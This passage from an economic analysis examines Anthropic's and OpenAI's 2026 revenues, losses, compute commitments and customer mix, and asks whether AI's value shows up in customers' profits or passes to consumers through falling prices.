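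Repeat purchases help to distinguish lasting demand from experiments. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Few firms would increase their spending that much after a failed experiment. But these customers started with small bills, and a year is a short time for a large company to decide whether a tool has paid for itself.

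### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added third-quarter results to the accounts in its prospectus. The first-quarter revenue and operating loss in the table are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

| 2026 | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | −$1.7bn | −13% |
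| Second quarter | $11.6bn | +$1.0bn | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | −$0.6bn | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. On that basis, Anthropic made $1.62 billion in the first half of the year, or 10 per cent of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). On the ordinary basis, it lost $693 million.

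The biggest cost is compute, the data-centre capacity that runs the models. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, it took in $2.08. Of each dollar of revenue in that quarter, about 48 cents went on compute and 44 cents on staff, sales and other costs, which left 8 cents of operating profit.

Growth then slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and the profit became a loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation that it had spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than multi-year ones, and had recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations.

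Either item is large enough to explain the loss. If the short-term compute had been 11 per cent cheaper, Anthropic would have broken even at the operating level. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8 per cent of revenue. That margin is more cautious than the adjusted margin of 15 per cent because it still counts shares given to employees as a cost, and employees would presumably want more cash if they didn't get shares.

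The headline net losses are far bigger, at $80.7 billion for the first half and $23.3 billion for the third quarter. Most of these losses come from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for ten shares, now worth $10 each. If the shares rise to $50, the ten shares are worth $500, and the company records a $400 loss without paying out any money. Anthropic's notes produced $72.4 billion of the first-half loss in this way, as Nolan reports.

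The loss grew because investors thought the company was worth more. It does affect existing shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company after the exchange, but it is unrelated to whether customers pay more than Claude costs to supply. Cash is a better guide to that. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half, and Mowshowitz (2026) calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

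### Commitments of $895 billion

Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure over the next two decades. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the company's third-quarter rate.

To keep earning $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute, the company would need roughly $1.86 trillion in revenue from $895 billion of compute.

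| Period over which Anthropic uses the compute | Revenue needed per year | Compared with the third quarter's pace ($68bn a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | $93bn | 1.4 times |
| 10 years | $186bn | 2.7 times |
| 5 years | $372bn | 5.5 times |

The first two rows don't look impossible for a company whose revenue grew twelvefold in a year. The risk is that revenue could fall while costs stay fixed. *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* (Fried, 2026) points out that many customers pay by use and make no multi-year commitment, while Anthropic owes minimum payments however little capacity it uses. Tully found that 70 per cent of $630 billion in contracts listed in the October version of the prospectus were non-cancellable, but either side can end the SpaceX contract, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, with 90 days' notice.

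Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November and raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That money and the $146.6 billion in cash, investments and credit it had at the end of September would cover about a quarter of the commitments. Customers or further investors have to provide the rest. A high share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn, so it is not separate evidence that customers are benefiting.

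### OpenAI's finances

OpenAI has delayed its share listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), so its figures come from press reports on its investor documents and audited 2025 accounts. The 2025 totals are from Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026), and the figures for the latest quarters are from Dina's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

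| Period | Revenue | Operating costs | Costs per $1 of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.7bn | $12.5bn | $3.37 |
| 2025 | $13.1bn | $34.0bn | $2.60 |
| Second quarter, 2026 | $6.7bn | about $16.8bn | $2.50 |
| Third quarter, 2026 | $10bn | about $20.9bn | $2.09 |

The improvement is encouraging for OpenAI, but part of it may come from accounting. The 2026 costs are calculated from adjusted losses, which usually leave out some expenses that the full-year figures include.

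Because of these losses, its sales alone don't show that it creates value for the economy. Suppose a customer pays $1 for a service that is worth $1.50 to them but costs $2.09 to provide. The customer gains 50 cents and the investors lose $1.09, so the economy is 59 cents worse off. Investors would then be paying for some of what customers gain from AI.

However, OpenAI's costs in 2025 included $19.2 billion for research and development, most of which could pay off in later years. Without it, costs were $14.8 billion against revenue of $13.1 billion, so the company lost about 13 cents on each dollar of sales before research. That is a much smaller subsidy, but research may not be optional. Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. If OpenAI's customers are similar, the company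 would soon have little to sell without new models, so its research is closer to a running cost than to a long-term investment.

Companies often calculate annualised revenue from their latest month, which is useful if they keep growing but misleading if that month was unusually good. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, but four quarters like its third would bring in only $40 billion. If OpenAI used its latest month, September brought in $4.2 billion, more than 40 per cent of the quarter's revenue. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the $50 billion was $20 billion below what the company had told investors a month before.

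### Money that goes round between AI firms

Investors in AI companies are often their suppliers too, so some of the suppliers' sales may be paid for with money they invested. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, which spends it all on renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company reports $10 billion in sales, although nobody outside the two firms has bought anything.

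OpenAI's 2025 accounts give a rough idea of how much money passes between AI companies and their investors. *OpenAI财务数据* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the accounts, lists the payments between OpenAI and two of its largest investors. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion, more than OpenAI's total revenue. Microsoft paid OpenAI $303 million and the Japanese company SoftBank paid it $867 million, together about 9 per cent of that revenue.

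So investors' money probably adds much more to cloud companies' sales than to AI developers' sales. The developers' revenue mostly comes from outside customers, which makes it a more reliable guide to what AI is worth to its users than their suppliers' revenue. Adding the two together would also count the same dollar twice, once when a customer pays OpenAI and again when OpenAI pays Microsoft.

Anthropic's links with its suppliers are at least as close. Nearly half of its first-half revenue came through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are also its investors, suppliers and competitors. The buyers in those marketplaces can be ordinary companies, so this revenue isn't necessarily circular. But it makes Anthropic's revenue harder to compare with OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts everything a customer pays through a cloud partner, while OpenAI counts only its own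 share of some partner sales. If the cloud companies kept 20 per cent of half of Anthropic's sales, its third-quarter revenue would be about $15.3 billion when counting only its own share.

Some of the debt depends on these links too. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a vehicle that bought Google's chips and leases them back to Anthropic. The vehicle owes about $35 billion, of which the chip company Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion. If customers spent less than Anthropic expects, the losses could reach Broadcom and its lenders as well as Anthropic's shareholders.

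### Which customers pay, and how much of it is for coding

Evidence that AI creates value everywhere would have to include revenue from many industries. Anthropic publishes the number of customers by how much they spent over the previous twelve months.

| Spending in the past year | Customers at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least $100,000 | more than 11,900 |
| More than $1 million | more than 1,900 |
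| More than $10 million | about 250 |

A year earlier, only 950 customers spent $100,000 or more. Half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, now spend at least that much. Few of those roughly 250 companies can be software firms, so this is good evidence that buyers come from many industries.

Anthropic's revenue is less evenly spread than its customers. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $8.3 billion of $33.2 billion, an average of about $1.7 billion each. Another 5 to 7 per cent came from customers who were breaking Anthropic's rules. Fried reports that some outside experts attribute much of this to distillation, which means querying a model an enormous number of times and training another model on the answers. If they are right, up to about $2 billion came from other AI developers copying Claude, and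 that revenue is little evidence of Claude's value to hospitals or banks.

None of these figures divides revenue by industry, so the best evidence on coding comes from one product. Early in 2026, Claude Code was bringing in more than $2.5 billion a year, about 18 per cent of Anthropic's total of about $14 billion. That share is lower than one might expect, given that the commentator Parekh attributes much of the company's growth to Claude Code.

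But 18 per cent is a minimum for coding as a whole, because programmers also use Claude through other companies' products, such as the code editor Cursor in METR's first trial, and Claude Code's revenue excludes those sales. Total revenue has also grown almost fivefold since February, so the share may have changed a lot. The $68 billion a year could come mostly from programmers or from customers across the economy, so a firm can't tell from the total whether Anthropic's sales prove anything about its own industry.

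Most of OpenAI's customers were consumers at first, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that businesses now provide most of its revenue. It began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February, and by August these were bringing in about $1 billion a year, only 2 per cent of the September revenue pace. Advertising revenue measures what access to users is worth to advertisers, not what the chatbot is worth to users.

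### Revenue compared with GDP and wages

Four quarters like the third would bring Anthropic $68 billion and OpenAI $40 billion, or $108 billion a year in all.

| Compared with | Size | AI revenue as a share |
|---|---|---|
| American GDP | about $30 trillion | 0.36% |
| Pay in the 44 occupations that GDPval covers | about $3 trillion | 3.6% |

Both shares are rough. They compare worldwide sales with American GDP and wages, which makes them too high, but they count only two companies' sales and leave out Google and many other AI sellers, which makes them too low. Even if the true total were three times as large, it would be about 1 per cent of GDP.

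AI can create more value than this small revenue, but the revenue can be used to check claims about value. The 2.25 per cent gain in the earlier size check would be worth about $675 billion a year in the United States. If customers spend $108 billion, each of those dollars would have to produce more than $6 of value. A gain of 0.6 per cent, worth $180 billion, would require less than $2 of value per dollar spent.

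Customers could be getting an average of $6 per dollar spent, since the contract-review firm gets $10, but that would be an extraordinary return. Firms that saw such returns would have good reason to buy much more. Customers' growing bills partly fit this, but the low spending of big companies doesn't. Anthropic's Fortune 500 customers spent less than 0.1 per cent of their total expenses on its products in the third quarter. They may be early in adopting AI, as the analyst Ben Bajarin argues, or they may have found only a few uses worth paying for.

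### Customers' profits

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 37 per cent of companies report some effect of AI on operating profit, however small. The share is the same as before, although the models have improved greatly. This is some of the better evidence that higher test scores don't quickly lead to better results for buyers.

The consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies and concluded that "the value didn't arrive", according to Axios, with 40 per cent reporting that AI had cut costs by less than 10 per cent. How much they saved depends on which costs they had in mind. A 9 per cent cut in all of a company's costs would be a large saving, but the same cut in one small department's costs would barely pay for the project. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called companies' concern about the cost of AI "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

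The simplest reason a real gain might not show up in profits is that spending on AI is still small. Suppose a company with revenue of $22 billion and expenses of $20 billion spends 0.1 per cent of those expenses, or $20 million, on Claude. A typical Fortune 500 customer could spend about as much at that rate. If each dollar saves $3, the company gains $40 million after paying for the AI. That adds 2 per cent to its $2 billion profit, an increase it would struggle to tell apart from the effect of an ordinary change in sales.

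Competition can keep a gain of any size from showing up in a firm's profits. After competitors forced its price down, the contract-review firm earned less than it had before AI, so comparing the two years would suggest that AI had reduced its profit. But a firm without the tool would have done much worse, because it would still be paying its lawyers $100,000 to do work that now sold for $75,000.

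| Per month, at a price of $150 | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Wages and AI fees | $55,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit or loss | +$20,000 | −$25,000 |

The tool is worth $45,000 a month to the firm compared with not having it, the same as before the price cut. When surveys ask whether AI has affected profit, some respondents probably make one comparison and some the other, and in this case their answers would be opposite.

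### How falling prices pass gains to consumers

Competition also lowers the prices that AI sellers can charge. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $10 in computing this year would cost 77 cents next year and 6 cents the year after. If customers kept buying the same amount of AI at the same level of ability, the industry's revenue would fall by 92 per cent a year, while customers would get the same benefit.

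Revenue has grown because customers buy more and keep moving to better models that cost more. Falling prices have had a surprisingly mild effect on Anthropic's sales. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so the reduction was 3 to 4 per cent. A 13-fold fall in price over a year is nearly 50 per cent a quarter. Both figures can be right because customers take most of the improvement as better work and only a little of it as lower bills.

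OpenAI's revenue rose nearly 50 per cent in the third quarter, which a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times attributes partly to "aggressive price cuts". Because revenue rose while prices fell, customers must have bought much more, although OpenAI also had new models to offer.

GDPval's cost formula gives an idea of how the gain is divided. On the earlier estimate for GPT-5.5, the buyer saves about $200 a task and the seller of the model receives $18 before its own costs. If the buyer's competitors do the same and prices fall, the $200 goes to the buyer's customers instead, as consumer surplus that appears in neither company's accounts.

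The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators in the United States had captured only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since the late 1940s, and that consumers had received most of the rest. If AI is similar, we should expect its sellers to earn small profits even if the technology is valuable.

### Why the claim becomes harder to refute

Consumer surplus is a good explanation of small profits, but relying on it can make the claim that AI creates value impossible to disprove with profit figures. High profits would be taken as evidence of value, and low profits as evidence that competition had passed the value on to customers. The same argument would work just as well for a product that did nothing.

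This explanation makes predictions that can be checked. If competition is passing the gains on to customers, prices should fall or quality should rise in the industries that use AI most, relative to other industries. Customers should buy more legal reviews or financial analysis as these get cheaper. Firms that adopted AI early should have earned unusually high profits until competitors caught up.

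So far, the evidence on prices is not very favourable. Software is probably the field in which AI helps most, so one would look for lower prices there first, but Carollo and colleagues found that software prices have risen. This doesn't refute the explanation, because software companies may be paying more for computing or adding AI features that make the product better. The output of legal services has been flat, which we would not expect if cheaper reviews had brought in many more clients.

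Another test is whether customers would keep buying AI services without the subsidies. At its third-quarter sales, OpenAI would have to double its prices to cover its costs, and some customers would leave. Those who stayed would show that the service is worth its full cost to them. Anthropic is closer to passing this test, since its customers already pay about as much as the company spends.

Firms don't have to wait for that. OpenAI's *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), by its finance chief, Sarah Friar, recommends dividing the full cost of a kind of work, including employees' time, review, retries and rework, by the number of tasks that meet the required standard. In the contract-review firm, each review cost $200 before AI. With AI, 500 reviews cost $55,000. If 40 of them failed and lawyers redid them at $200 each, the total would be $63,000, or $126 per acceptable review, a saving of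 37 per cent.

Friar works for a company that sells AI, and the calculation leaves out mistakes that nobody notices. But a firm can do the calculation from its own records, and the result doesn't change when a competitor cuts its prices.
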